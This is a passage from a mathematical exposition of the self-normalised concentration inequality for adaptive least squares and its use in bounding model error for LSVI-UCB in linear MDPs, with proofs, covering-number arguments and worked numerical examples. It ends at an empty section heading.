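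Reinforcement learning routinely produces this effect. A pair whose estimated value is too low gets no more visits, so the underestimate persists, while an overestimate attracts visits until it shrinks. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, whose inequality this section covers, say that Auer, Li and colleagues, and Walsh and colleagues overlooked the problem in three earlier papers on linear bandits.

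How much can adaptive choice inflate the length? Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Normalized Martingales and Uniform Regret Bounds for Linear Regression*, answer this with an exact formula. Let $w_i=\|\phi_i\|_{\Lambda_{i-1}^{-1}}$ be the width of $\phi_i$ just before observation i. For noise of ±1,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|Z_i\|_{\Lambda_i^{-1}}^2\,\big|\,\text{past}\big]=\|Z_{i-1}\|_{\Lambda_{i-1}^{-1}}^2+\frac{w_i^2-\big(\phi_i^\top\Lambda_{i-1}^{-1}Z_{i-1}\big)^2}{1+w_i^2}.$$

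The term in brackets is the noise that the current estimate already contains at $\phi_i$. With fixed features, subtracting its square keeps the total below d. But in two or more dimensions there is always a direction in which the current noise is zero. If every feature points in such a direction, each step adds the full $w_i^2/(1+w_i^2)$. Chen and colleagues hold $w_i$ at a constant r, so the expected squared length after n steps is $nr^2/(1+r^2)$. For large r this is close to n, the largest squared length possible with noise of ±1.

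That construction needs features that grow exponentially. In a linear MDP no feature is longer than 1 and λ does not shrink, so the widths cannot stay constant. The same formula shows what limits the damage. Adding $\phi_i\phi_i^\top$ to the Gram matrix multiplies its determinant by $1+w_i^2$, and $x/(1+x)\le\log(1+x)$ for every x ≥ 0. Summing over the observations therefore gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Z_n\|_{\Lambda_n^{-1}}^2\le\mathbb{E}\,\log\frac{\det\Lambda_n}{\lambda^d}.$$

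So for adaptive features, the logarithm of a determinant replaces d. This result holds only in expectation, and the proofs for linear MDPs need one that holds with high probability.

### The inequality

Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, proved such a statement in 2011 for linear bandits. It makes three assumptions.

Let $\mathcal F_i$ stand for all the information available after observation i. The feature vector $\phi_i$ may depend in any way on $\mathcal F_{i-1}$, which includes all earlier features and noise, but not on anything that happens later. Next, the noise $\varepsilon_i$ is σ-sub-Gaussian given the past:

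$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{c\,\varepsilon_i}\,\big|\,\mathcal F_{i-1}\big]\le e^{c^2\sigma^2/2}\qquad\text{for every real number } c.$$

A normal variable with mean zero and variance σ² satisfies this condition with equality. Any variable with mean zero that stays in an interval of length 2σ satisfies it with slack. The condition implies that the conditional mean is zero. The starting matrix $\Lambda_0$ is positive definite and does not depend on the data. In ridge regression it is λI.

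Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all n ≥ 0 simultaneously,

$$\|Z_n\|_{\Lambda_n^{-1}}^2\le2\sigma^2\log\frac{\det(\Lambda_n)^{1/2}\det(\Lambda_0)^{-1/2}}{\delta}=\sigma^2\left[\log\frac{\det\Lambda_n}{\det\Lambda_0}+2\log\frac1\delta\right].$$

The inequality is called "self-normalised" because the matrix $\Lambda_n$ that normalises the sum is built from the same random features as the sum. The theorem assumes nothing about the features' length, distribution or independence.

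At step h of an episodic MDP, $\mathcal F_{i-1}$ contains everything up to and including the agent's choice of $a_i$ in episode i, so the first two assumptions hold. Because the bound holds for all n at once, it remains valid if the learner checks it after every episode or stops at a time that depends on the data.

### The proof

Dividing the noise by σ reduces the claim to σ = 1. Take any fixed vector x in $\mathbb{R}^d$ and define

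$$M_n(x)=\exp\Big(x^\top Z_n-\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x^\top\phi_i)^2\Big),\qquad M_0(x)=1.$$

Observation $i$ multiplies $M_{i-1}(x)$ by $\exp\big(x^\top\phi_i\,\varepsilon_i-\tfrac12(x^\top\phi_i)^2\big)$. Given the past, $x^\top\phi_i$ is fixed, so the sub-Gaussian condition with $c=x^\top\phi_i$ bounds the expected factor by 1. Hence the expectation of $M_n(x)$ given the past is at most $M_{n-1}(x)$, so $M_n(x)$ is a supermartingale that starts at 1. This holds even if the learner chooses $\phi_i$ adaptively, as long as it does so before $\varepsilon_i$ appears.

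Once the features span all directions, $M_n(x)$ is largest for a given outcome at $x=G_n^{-1}Z_n$, where $G_n=\Lambda_n-\lambda I$. Its logarithm there is half the squared $G_n^{-1}$-norm of $Z_n$. Apart from the regularisation, this norm is the quantity to bound, but the supermartingale property holds only for an $x$ chosen beforehand, and this $x$ depends on the noise.

The method of mixtures gets round this by averaging over all x with weights chosen in advance. Let x follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance I/λ, independent of everything else, and set

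$$\bar M_n=\Big(\frac{\lambda}{2\pi}\Big)^{d/2}\int_{\mathbb{R}^d}M_n(x)\,e^{-\lambda\|x\|^2/2}\,dx.$$

An average of supermartingales with fixed weights is again a supermartingale, and $\bar M_0=1$. Vectors close to the best $x$ contribute to the average wherever the best $x$ is.

The integral has a closed form. The exponent inside it is $x^\top Z_n-\tfrac12x^\top G_nx-\tfrac\lambda2\|x\|^2$, and the two quadratic terms combine into $-\tfrac12x^\top\Lambda_nx$. Completing the square gives

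$$x^\top Z_n-\tfrac12x^\top\Lambda_nx=\tfrac12\|Z_n\|_{\Lambda_n^{-1}}^2-\tfrac12\|x-\Lambda_n^{-1}Z_n\|_{\Lambda_n}^2.$$

The first term does not involve x. The second is the exponent of a normal density with covariance $\Lambda_n^{-1}$, whose integral is $(2\pi)^{d/2}\det(\Lambda_n)^{-1/2}$. Therefore

$$\bar M_n=\Big(\frac{\lambda^d}{\det\Lambda_n}\Big)^{1/2}\exp\Big(\tfrac12\|Z_n\|_{\Lambda_n^{-1}}^2\Big).$$

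This step produces the determinant, which measures how much narrower the peak around $\Lambda_n^{-1}Z_n$ is than the normal distribution used for the average. The published proof by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues reaches the same expression by completing the square twice, but it uses the inverse of $G_n$, which does not exist until the features span all d directions. Working with $\Lambda_n$ from the start avoids this problem.

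The last step uses Ville's inequality, under which a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1 has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. For example, a gambler who starts with $1, never goes into debt and never gets better than fair odds has at most a 5% chance of ever holding $20. To prove the inequality, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 1/δ, or after N rounds if that comes first. The expected fortune is then still at most 1. It is also at least 1/δ times the probability of having reached 1/δ, so this probability is at most δ. This holds for every N, so it also holds with no limit on the number of rounds.

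Applying this to $\bar M_n$ gives $\bar M_n<1/\delta$ for all n with probability at least 1 − δ. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the theorem. *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas, 2023) presents the proof in this form, applying Ville's inequality directly to the mixture. The 2011 paper proves the same bound with a stopping-time argument that it traces to Freedman (1975).

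Most of the technique predates the 2011 theorem. Robbins and Siegmund used the method of mixtures in 1970 to study Brownian motion, and de la Peña, Lai and Shao developed it into a general theory of self-normalised processes, set out in their 2009 book. The 2011 paper acknowledges that its central lemma follows from a theorem in that book. *A variational approach to dimension-free self-normalized concentration* (Chugg and Ramdas, 2026) goes further and credits de la Peña and co-authors with the determinant bound for sub-Gaussian noise, well before the 2011 version that is usually cited. The 2011 paper contributed a short self-contained proof in discrete time and the application to least squares with adaptively chosen data, which is the form used in work on linear MDPs.

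### The determinant, and how the bound grows

The determinant depends on the data, but the normalisation $\|\phi_i\|\le1$ caps it. The eigenvalues of $\Lambda_n$ add up to its trace, which is $\lambda d+\sum_i\|\phi_i\|^2\le\lambda d+n$. The determinant is their product, and by the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means the product of d positive numbers with a given sum is largest when they are all equal. So

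$$\det\Lambda_n\le\Big(\lambda+\frac nd\Big)^d,\qquad \log\frac{\det\Lambda_n}{\lambda^d}\le d\log\Big(1+\frac{n}{\lambda d}\Big)\le d\log\Big(1+\frac n\lambda\Big).$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, then, for all n,

$$\|Z_n\|_{\Lambda_n^{-1}}\le\sigma\sqrt{d\log\Big(1+\frac{n}{\lambda d}\Big)+2\log\frac1\delta}.$$

Up to the logarithm, the length grows like √d, as it does for fixed features. Choosing the features adaptively adds at most a factor of about √log n. The terms for d and δ add inside the square root, so in high dimension, demanding much more certainty increases the bound only slightly.

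For d = 10, λ = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 8.7σ. If only one of these values changes at a time, increasing n a hundredfold raises the bound to 11.0σ, and making δ ten thousand times smaller raises it to 9.7σ. Quadrupling d to 40 has the largest effect, raising the bound to 15.1σ. This is a little less than double because the same data are spread over more directions.

The older bounds that handled adaptive features correctly are far larger. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues quote one by Dani, Hayes and Kakade from 2008 and derive another from a 2010 paper by Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis, and both are about 500σ in the same example. Much of the gap comes from constants, but there is also an extra factor of about √log n, which the 2011 proof removes by treating all sample sizes together. In a simulated two-dimensional bandit, the algorithm with the new bound had much lower regret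 than Dani and colleagues' algorithm.

The 2011 paper gives a shorter radius, $\sigma\sqrt{d\log((1+n/\lambda)/\delta)}$, which multiplies log(1/δ) by d instead of the theorem's 2. This bound is valid for d ≥ 2, though no tighter than the theorem's, but it is too small for d = 1. For example, with standard normal noise, φ = 1, λ = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the self-normalised sum exceeds it at n = 10 alone with probability about 0.00035, which is greater than δ.

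### One dimension, with numbers

Let d = 1, φ = 1, σ = 1 and λ = 1. Then $Z_n$ is just the sum of n noise terms, $\Lambda_n=n+1$, and the theorem reads

$$|Z_n|\le\sqrt{(n+1)\Big[\log(n+1)+2\log\frac1\delta\Big]}\qquad\text{for all } n.$$

For n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{101\times(4.62+5.99)}\approx33$. Hoeffding's inequality, applied at n = 100 alone, gives $\sqrt{2n\log(2/\delta)}\approx27$, so the bound that covers every sample size is about a fifth larger. A crude union bound that splits δ equally among the first hundred sample sizes gives 41.

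| n | Self-normalised, valid for all n | Hoeffding, valid only at this n | Hoeffding with a union bound up to n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 | 27 | 41 |
| 10,000 | 390 | 272 | 508 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,450 | 2,716 | 5,917 |

The gap to Hoeffding widens slowly, because log(n + 1) grows with n. *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011), an earlier version of the same work, remarks that the log n in the worst-case bound cannot be removed, and cites the 2009 book for the reason. In one dimension with φ equal to 0 or 1, sharper arguments do replace it with log log n.

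The earlier version also covers a learner that tries an action only occasionally, so φ is 1 on the rounds when it does and 0 on the others. The self-normalised bound then depends on the number of tries N, not the number of rounds. After 5 tries in 10,000 rounds, it bounds the sum by 6.8, whereas the union bound over all the rounds gives 11.4. Most state-action pairs in a linear MDP are in this situation, since the learner visits a few often and the rest rarely.

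### The model error for one fixed value function

For a fixed V with values in [0, H], the noise $\varepsilon_i$ has mean zero given the past and stays in an interval of length H, so it is sub-Gaussian with σ = H/2. Putting this together with the bias bound $H\sqrt{\lambda d}$ from the ridge decomposition gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all n and all pairs (s,a),

$$\big|\big((\hat P-P)V\big)(s,a)\big|\le\left[\frac H2\sqrt{d\log\Big(1+\frac{n}{\lambda d}\Big)+2\log\frac1\delta}+H\sqrt{\lambda d}\right]\|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Lambda_n^{-1}}.$$

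For constant λ and δ, the bracket is of order $H\sqrt{d\log n}$. For rewards, the same argument with σ = 1/2 gives the radius of order √d.

With d = 10, H = 10, λ = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the noise contributes 43 to the bracket and the bias 32, so β is about 75. A pair with an effective sample count of 1,000 then has an error of at most 2.4. An estimate clipped to [0, 10] can never be off by more than 10, so the bound is uninformative until the effective count passes about 56. Hoeffding's inequality for a single pair with m direct observations has 13.6 in place of 75. β is 5.5 times larger because the self-normalised bound holds at every pair, including pairs the learner has never visited, and at every sample size.

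Some of the 75 comes from setting λ = 1. A smaller λ lowers the bias and raises the noise term only logarithmically. At λ = 0.01 the bias contributes 3 and the noise 55, so β is about 58. The widths grow as λ shrinks, but noticeably only in directions with hardly any data.

In the van example, d = 2 and the 925 transitions gave a Gram matrix with determinant 8,730. The logarithm of this determinant is 9.1, compared with a worst case of 12.3 for d = 2 and n = 925. The noise term is $5\sqrt{9.1+6.0}\approx19.4$ and the bias term is 14.1, so β ≈ 33.5. This limits the error to 1.1 at the pair with 900 observations, 3.3 at the midpoint (0.5, 0.5), and 8.6 at (0, 1), where the roads are certainly blocked. The limit of 8.6 is hardly better than knowing that V lies between 0 and 10.

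At the pair with 25 observations, the noise bound is 3.7, while the standard deviation of the noise is at most 0.39 for a V whose next-state values have standard deviation 2. The bound is nearly ten times larger than 0.39. A factor of 2.5 comes from using the worst case H/2 = 5 instead of 2, and the remaining factor of 3.9 comes from covering all directions and sample sizes with 95% probability.

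A learner needs the bound at each of the H steps. Replacing δ by δ/H achieves this and adds only 2 log H inside the square root. Dividing δ by the number of functions likewise extends the bound to any finite list of value functions fixed in advance. In the example with d = 10, a list of a million functions raises the square root only from 8.7 to 10.1. But the bound does not cover the learner's own estimate $\hat V_{h+1}$, because that estimate comes from the same data and so the noise terms no longer have mean zero given the past.

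### Recent refinements

Work since 2023 has changed the inequality's proof, its constants and the range of noise it covers, but none of it improves on the worst-case order $H\sqrt d$ for a fixed $V$ in a linear MDP.

Chugg and Ramdas replace the mixture with a variational argument. They average the logarithm of $M_n(x)$ over a distribution that may depend on the data, rather than averaging $M_n(x)$ itself over one normal distribution fixed in advance. The resulting bound includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the chosen distribution is from the fixed one. For sub-Gaussian noise they choose the normal distribution centred at $\Lambda_n^{-1}Z_n$ with covariance $\Lambda_n^{-1}$. The divergence then contributes the log-determinant and the other terms cancel, which leaves the 2011 bound with the same constants. The argument also extends to several families of heavier-tailed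 noise. In a linear MDP the transition noise lies in an interval of length H, so this extension matters only if rewards are unbounded.

The general version would also suit an exploring agent poorly, because it divides by $1-\sqrt\alpha$, where α is λ over the smallest eigenvalue of $\Lambda_n$. As long as some direction has no data, α equals 1 and the bound is infinite. In the van example, the Gram matrix has smallest eigenvalue 14, and even with the best tuning the general bound would be about 1.9 times the sub-Gaussian one.

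Flynn, Reeb and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Algorithms for Stochastic Linear Bandits Using Tail Bounds for Martingale Mixtures*, keep the mixture but let its distribution change as data arrive. If the learner can already predict the next observation well, it can centre the mixture on that prediction and make it narrow. They prove that the resulting confidence sets are tighter than those of 2011, although the improvement is again in constants. Bandit algorithms that use these sets did better in hyperparameter tuning, but the tightest version needs more computation because it solves a convex optimisation problem for each upper confidence bound.

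Several of these papers call their bounds "dimension-free". Chugg and Ramdas use the word for a bound with no separate factor of d, and note that the log-determinant can itself grow in proportion to d. By this definition the 2011 inequality is already dimension-free if we keep the determinant instead of replacing it with its worst case. Keeping it gives a tighter bound when the data occupy few directions. Suppose d = 1,000 but all visited features lie in a subspace of dimension 5. After 10,000 observations the log-determinant is at most 38, while the worst case for d = 1,000 is about 2,400, so the noise bound falls from 49σ to 6.6σ. The bias bound $H\sqrt{\lambda d}$ still contains the full dimension.

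The idea is most useful when d is infinite. Whitehouse and colleagues apply the inequality to kernel bandits, where feature vectors have infinitely many entries, and tune λ to the smoothness of the kernel. This lets them prove sublinear regret for a standard algorithm in cases where earlier analyses could not. They say the choice of λ matters little for regret in linear bandits with finite d.

A separate paper by the same three authors replaces the determinant with eigenvalues and proves a bound of order $\sqrt{\log\log\gamma_{\max}+d\log\kappa}$, where $\gamma_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix and κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest. When data cover all directions evenly, κ stays near 1 and the log n disappears. An agent that comes to prefer a few good actions collects uneven data, which makes κ large. In both cases, the two bounds differ only by logarithmic factors.

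Bernstein-type versions use the variance of the noise where the sub-Gaussian bound uses its range. Martinez-Taboada, Gonzalez and Ramdas (2026), in *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity*, prove one whose leading term for noise with standard deviation v is

$$v\,\sqrt{2\log\frac2\delta}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{w_i^2}{1+w_i^2}}.$$

The summands are the increments from the formula of Chen and colleagues, so the sum is at most the log-determinant. The log(1/δ) term multiplies the determinant term rather than adding to it. When n and d are large, the Bernstein bound is tighter than the sub-Gaussian one only if $v\sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)}$ is below H/2. For H = 10 and δ = 0.05 this means v < 1.8, so the Bernstein bound is no tighter for a value function whose next-state values have standard deviation 2. Martinez-Taboada and colleagues also note that their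 constants are slightly larger and that the 2011 bound is sharper when the variance is close to the sub-Gaussian limit.

The Bernstein bound multiplies d by log(1/δ), which matters more when a union bound has to cover many functions. Suppose it covers about $e^{d^2}$ functions, a plausible number for value functions with d² parameters. Then log(1/δ) becomes d², so the sub-Gaussian bound has $\sqrt{d+d^2}$, which is of order d, while the Bernstein bound has $\sqrt{d\cdot d^2}=d^{3/2}$. Using the Bernstein bound naively in a linear MDP would therefore make the rate worse. Algorithms that benefit from Bernstein inequalities weight each transition by its estimated variance and apply the inequality to a function that needs no union bound.

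Akhavan, Shidani and Ayoub (2025), in *A dimension-free Bernstein-type inequality for self-normalised martingales*, measure $Z_n$ in a norm whose matrix weights each $\phi_i\phi_i^\top$ by the conditional variance of its noise, so the bounds are tighter in directions where that variance is low. Earlier results of this kind depended explicitly on d, while theirs depends on the log-determinant. The constants are not meant for practical use. For noise in [−1, 1], d = 10, n = 10,000 and a regularisation of about 20, the stated radius is around 370, though they say longer proofs would reduce it. For linear MDPs with moderate d, the result widens the scope of the inequality but does not change the rate.

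The most surprising addition links the inequality to a problem with no probability in it. In online linear regression a forecaster sees $\phi_i$, predicts a number $\hat y_i$, and then learns the outcome. Its regret is the extra squared error compared with the best fixed coefficient vector in hindsight, where the vector also pays the ridge penalty. If the outcomes are the noise terms $\varepsilon_i$, then for any forecaster, as Chen and colleagues show by completing the square,

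$$\|Z_n\|_{\Lambda_n^{-1}}^2=\text{regret}_n+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(2\hat y_i\varepsilon_i-\hat y_i^2\big).$$

The forecaster fixes $\hat y_i$ before $\varepsilon_i$ appears, so dividing the last sum by 2σ² and exponentiating gives a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sum stays below 2σ² log(1/δ) for all n. Any bound on a forecaster's regret therefore gives a concentration inequality. The forecaster of Vovk, Azoury and Warmuth has regret at most d log(1 + n/λ) on every sequence with outcomes in [−1, 1] and features of length at most 1. Substituting this regret bound recovers this section's bound for noise in [−1, 1] without a Gaussian integral.

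Chen and colleagues use the link to show that one can drop the ridge term and the limit on feature length in one dimension, with a loss of order log n. The construction with exponentially growing features rules this out in two or more dimensions. If the distribution of each new feature vector cannot concentrate too sharply, they recover a bound without regularisation, but the squared length then grows like √(dn), up to logarithms and a constant for the concentration, which is much weaker than d log n. Linear MDPs have bounded features and allow any choice of λ, so the 2011 inequality remains the better choice for them.

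## Covering the value functions that depend on the data

The radius of order $H\sqrt d$ holds for a value function chosen before the data arrive, but a learner that plans with its own estimates uses value functions that depend on the data. Jin and colleagues extended the bound to the value functions of one algorithm, LSVI-UCB (least-squares value iteration with an upper-confidence bonus), with a larger radius of order $dH$.

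### The update rule of LSVI-UCB

At the start of episode k the algorithm holds k − 1 past transitions for each step. Write $\phi_h^\tau$ for the feature vector of the pair it visited at step h of episode τ. Starting from $V_{H+1}^k=0$, it works backwards from step H to step 1 and computes

$$\Lambda_h^k=\lambda I+\sum_{\tau=1}^{k-1}\phi_h^\tau(\phi_h^\tau)^\top,\qquad w_h^k=(\Lambda_h^k)^{-1}\sum_{\tau=1}^{k-1}\phi_h^\tau\big[r_h(s_h^\tau,a_h^\tau)+V_{h+1}^k(s_{h+1}^\tau)\big],$$

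$$Q_h^k(s,a)=\min\Big\{\phi(s,a)^\top w_h^k+\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top(\Lambda_h^k)^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\;H\Big\},\qquad V_h^k(s)=\max_aQ_h^k(s,a).$$

It then plays the episode, taking in each state the action with the largest $Q_h^k$.

The formula for $w_h^k$ is the joint ridge regression of reward and next value. The term with β is the exploration bonus, which is large where there is little data. To keep the learner from abandoning undervalued actions, the bonus must be at least as large as the model error, so the algorithm needs an explicit value for β, which a proof has to supply.

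The algorithm recomputes every old target in every episode. In episode 500, the regression target for a transition from episode 3 uses the value of $V_{h+1}^{500}$ at the transition's next state, although that function did not exist when the transition happened. This is necessary in a linear MDP because the coefficient vector $\int V\,d\mu_h$ changes with $V$, so a regression with targets from different value functions would mix different coefficient vectors.

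### Why the fixed-V bound does not apply

For a fixed V, the noise term $V(s_{h+1}^\tau)-(P_hV)(s_h^\tau,a_h^\tau)$ has mean zero given the past, as the self-normalised inequality requires. Now put $V_{h+1}^k$ in place of V. This function depends on $\Lambda_{h+1}^k$, which is a sum over the feature vectors of the pairs visited at step h + 1. The states in those pairs are $s_{h+1}^1,\dots,s_{h+1}^{k-1}$, the very next states whose noise the inequality is supposed to control. The function therefore already contains information about each draw, and the mean of the noise term need not be zero. (Only the last step escapes, since $V_{H+1}^k$ is always 0.)

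The resulting error can be large. Suppose the learner visits the same state-action pair at step H − 1 in each of 10,000 episodes, and the next state is uniform over a million states. Each of these states has one action and its own coordinate in the feature vector. All rewards are 0, λ = 1, H = 10 and, for illustration, β = 10. The value estimate at step H is then just the bonus, which is 10 at a state the learner has never seen and 10/√2 ≈ 7.1 at a state it has seen once.

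Nearly all the observed next states occurred once, so the average of $V_H^k$ over the data is about 7.1. Its true average is about 9.97, because 99% of the states are unseen. The model error is 2.9, whereas Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed function gave 0.14 for the same sample size. More data from the same state-action pair would shrink the error only once the learner had seen a large fraction of the million states.

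The bonus causes the problem because each visit lowers it at the state reached, which makes the value function systematically lower at the observed states than elsewhere. Here d is at least a million, so the bound below would be useless. When d is small, the value function has too few parameters to differ this much between the observed states and the rest.

### The class of value functions

The remedy is to prove the bound for every function the algorithm could produce. Whatever the data turn out to be, $V_{h+1}^k$ then lies in the set to which the bound applies. That set must not depend on the data. For LSVI-UCB it is the parametric class already introduced,

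$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\max_a\Big[\phi(s,a)^\top w+\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)}\Big],\,H\Big\}$$

with $\|w\|\le L$, $0\le\beta\le B$ and all eigenvalues of Λ at least λ. The eigenvalue condition holds for every Gram matrix by construction. B is any number at least as large as the β that the algorithm uses.

A value for L follows from the regression formula. Let n = k − 1 be the number of past transitions, and let v be any unit vector. Each target is at most 2H in absolute value, so applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality twice gives

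$$|v^\top w_h^k|\le2H\sum_{\tau=1}^{n}\big|v^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi_\tau\big|\le2H\Big(\sum_{\tau=1}^{n}v^\top\Lambda^{-1}v\Big)^{1/2}\Big(\sum_{\tau=1}^{n}\phi_\tau^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi_\tau\Big)^{1/2}\le2H\sqrt{\frac{dn}{\lambda}}.$$

The first sum has n terms of at most 1/λ. The second is the trace of $\Lambda^{-1}(\Lambda-\lambda I)$, which is less than d because its d eigenvalues are all below 1. With d = H = 10, λ = 1 and n = 10,000, L is about 6,300, while the true coefficient vector of reward plus next value has length at most $(H+1)\sqrt d\approx35$. This gap matters little because L will appear only inside a logarithm.

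LSVI-UCB caps its estimates at H but sets no lower limit, which both the bound on the targets and the concentration lemma of Jin and colleagues require. Replacing negative estimates with 0 fixes this. The change does no harm because true values are never negative, and the counting argument below works unchanged.

### Counting the functions

The class is infinite, so a union bound over all its members is impossible. An ε-cover replaces the class with a finite set of functions. For every V in the class, the set contains a function that differs from V by at most ε at every state. The covering number $\mathcal N_\varepsilon$ is the size of the smallest such set.

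The count starts from the covering number of a ball. In p dimensions, $(1+2R/\rho)^p$ points suffice to come within ρ of every point in a ball of radius R. Place points in the ball one at a time, each more than ρ from all the earlier ones, until no more fit. Every point of the ball is then within ρ of a chosen one. The balls of radius ρ/2 around the chosen points do not overlap, and they all lie inside a ball of radius R + ρ/2. Comparing volumes shows that there are at most $\big((R+\rho/2)/(\rho/2)\big)^p = (1+2R/\rho)^p$ chosen points.

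To use this, Jin and colleagues combine the two parameters of the bonus into one matrix, $A=\beta^2\Lambda^{-1}$. A function in the class then has only the parameters w and A, and the largest eigenvalue of A is at most B²/λ. Take two functions $V_1$ and $V_2$ with parameters $(w_1,A_1)$ and $(w_2,A_2)$. Capping at H and maximising over actions never increase the largest difference between two functions, so it is enough to compare the expressions inside the square brackets:

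$$|V_1(s)-V_2(s)|\le\max_a\Big[\big|(w_1-w_2)^\top\phi\big|+\big|\sqrt{\phi^\top A_1\phi}-\sqrt{\phi^\top A_2\phi}\big|\Big].$$

The first term is at most $\|w_1-w_2\|$, because features have length at most 1. For the second, $|\sqrt x-\sqrt y|\le\sqrt{|x-y|}$ for nonnegative x and y. Hence

$$\max_s|V_1(s)-V_2(s)|\le\|w_1-w_2\|+\sqrt{\|A_1-A_2\|_F}.$$

Neither the number of states nor the number of actions appears. The distance between two functions depends only on their d + d² parameters.

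It remains to cover the parameters. An ε/2-cover of the vectors w needs at most $(1+4L/\varepsilon)^d$ points. The matrices need a finer cover, of resolution ε²/4, because of the square root. As a list of d² numbers, A has length $\|A\|_F\le\sqrt d\,B^2/\lambda$, so $\big(1+8\sqrt d\,B^2/(\lambda\varepsilon^2)\big)^{d^2}$ points suffice. Some of these points may not be positive semidefinite, and for them the square root in the bonus may not exist. Replacing each point with the nearest positive semidefinite matrix fixes this and brings it no further from any matrix in the class. Multiplying the two counts gives

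$$\log\mathcal N_\varepsilon\le d\log\Big(1+\frac{4L}{\varepsilon}\Big)+d^2\log\Big(1+\frac{8\sqrt d\,B^2}{\lambda\varepsilon^2}\Big).$$

In the logarithm of the covering number, the vector w contributes a term of order d and the matrix in the bonus contributes a term of order d². Without a bonus, the second term would vanish and the radius would stay at order $H\sqrt d$ up to logarithmic factors. The extra factor of $\sqrt d$ in the radius therefore comes from exploring with an elliptical bonus inside the value function. Variance weighting can remove this factor, but it requires a different algorithm.

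Covering the parameters gives a smaller cover when there are many more than d² states. With fewer states, a direct cover of all functions from S states to [0, H] can be smaller. It takes about $(H/2\varepsilon)^S$ functions, so the logarithm of its size is $S\log(H/2\varepsilon)$. For one-hot features, d = SA, so d² = S²A² is far larger than S. With 100 states and 5 actions, the bonus matrix has 250,000 entries, while a value function is a list of 100 numbers.

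### The uniform bound

For a value function V, let

$$Z(V)=\sum_{\tau=1}^{n}\phi_\tau\big[V(s'_\tau)-(PV)(s_\tau,a_\tau)\big]$$

be the noise sum at one step. Any V in the class has a neighbour $\tilde V$ in the cover with $|V-\tilde V|\le\varepsilon$ everywhere. Since Z is linear in V,

$$\|Z(V)\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}^2\le2\,\|Z(\tilde V)\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}^2+2\,\|Z(V-\tilde V)\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}^2.$$

The functions in the cover do not depend on the data, so the self-normalised inequality applies to each of them. Giving each one a failure probability of $\delta/\mathcal N_\varepsilon$ makes the inequality hold for all of them at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Jin and colleagues let the functions take values between −H and H, which makes the noise H-sub-Gaussian.

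The second term is the discretisation error. Each of its n noise terms is at most 2ε in absolute value, and the $\Lambda^{-1}$-norm of $\sum_\tau\phi_\tau x_\tau$ is never larger than the ordinary length of the list $(x_1,\dots,x_n)$. So $\|Z(V-\tilde V)\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}^2\le4n\varepsilon^2$. Together, for all V in the class,

$$\|Z(V)\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}^2\le4H^2\Big[\frac d2\log\frac{n+\lambda}{\lambda}+\log\frac{\mathcal N_\varepsilon}{\delta}\Big]+8n\varepsilon^2.$$

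The last term in the published lemma is the looser $8n^2\varepsilon^2/\lambda$. To keep even this term comparable to the others, the proof sets $\varepsilon = dH/n$, which makes it $8d^2H^2$ when $\lambda = 1$. Shrinking $\varepsilon$ as $n$ grows increases the bracket only logarithmically, because $\varepsilon$ appears there only in $\log\mathcal N_\varepsilon$.

The term d² log(…) now dominates, and taking the square root gives a noise sum of order dH up to logarithms. Adding the regularisation bias from the ridge decomposition yields the result. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every state, every action and every V in the class,

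$$\big|\big((\hat P-P)V\big)(s,a)\big|\le\Big[\max_{V'}\|Z(V')\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}+H\sqrt{\lambda d}\Big]\,\|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Lambda^{-1}},$$

where the maximum runs over the class and the bound on it is the one just proved. Since $V_{h+1}^k$ belongs to the class, the bound covers the function that the fixed-V inequality could not. As before, replacing δ by δ/H covers all H steps.

### Choosing β when the bound depends on β

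The choice of β is circular. The bonus coefficient β must be at least as large as the bracket, but the bracket depends on B, the largest β in the class, because a larger B makes the class bigger.

The logarithm rescues the choice. Jin and colleagues set $\beta=c_\beta\,dH\sqrt\iota$ with $\iota=\log(2dT/\delta)$ and an unknown constant $c_\beta$. The model error is then at most $c'dH\sqrt{\iota+\log(c_\beta+1)}$ times the width, where $c'$ does not depend on $c_\beta$. So the constant has to satisfy

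$$c'\sqrt{\iota+\log(c_\beta+1)}\le c_\beta\sqrt\iota.$$

The right-hand side grows linearly in $c_\beta$ and the left-hand side only like $\sqrt{\log c_\beta}$, so a large enough $c_\beta$ satisfies the condition. Dividing both sides by $\sqrt{\iota}$ shows that the condition is hardest to meet when $\iota$ is small. Since $\iota \ge \log 2$, a constant that works for $\iota = \log 2$ works for all $d$, $H$ and $T$.

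The proof states the result as a comparison with an arbitrary fixed policy π, in the form that the regret argument needs:

$$\phi(s,a)^\top w_h^k-Q_h^\pi(s,a)=\big(P_h(V_{h+1}^k-V_{h+1}^\pi)\big)(s,a)+\Delta_h^k(s,a),\qquad|\Delta_h^k(s,a)|\le\beta\,\|\phi(s,a)\|_{(\Lambda_h^k)^{-1}}.$$

The first term on the right is the error carried over from the next step, and Δ is the new error at step h, including the error in the reward estimate.

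### The bound in numbers

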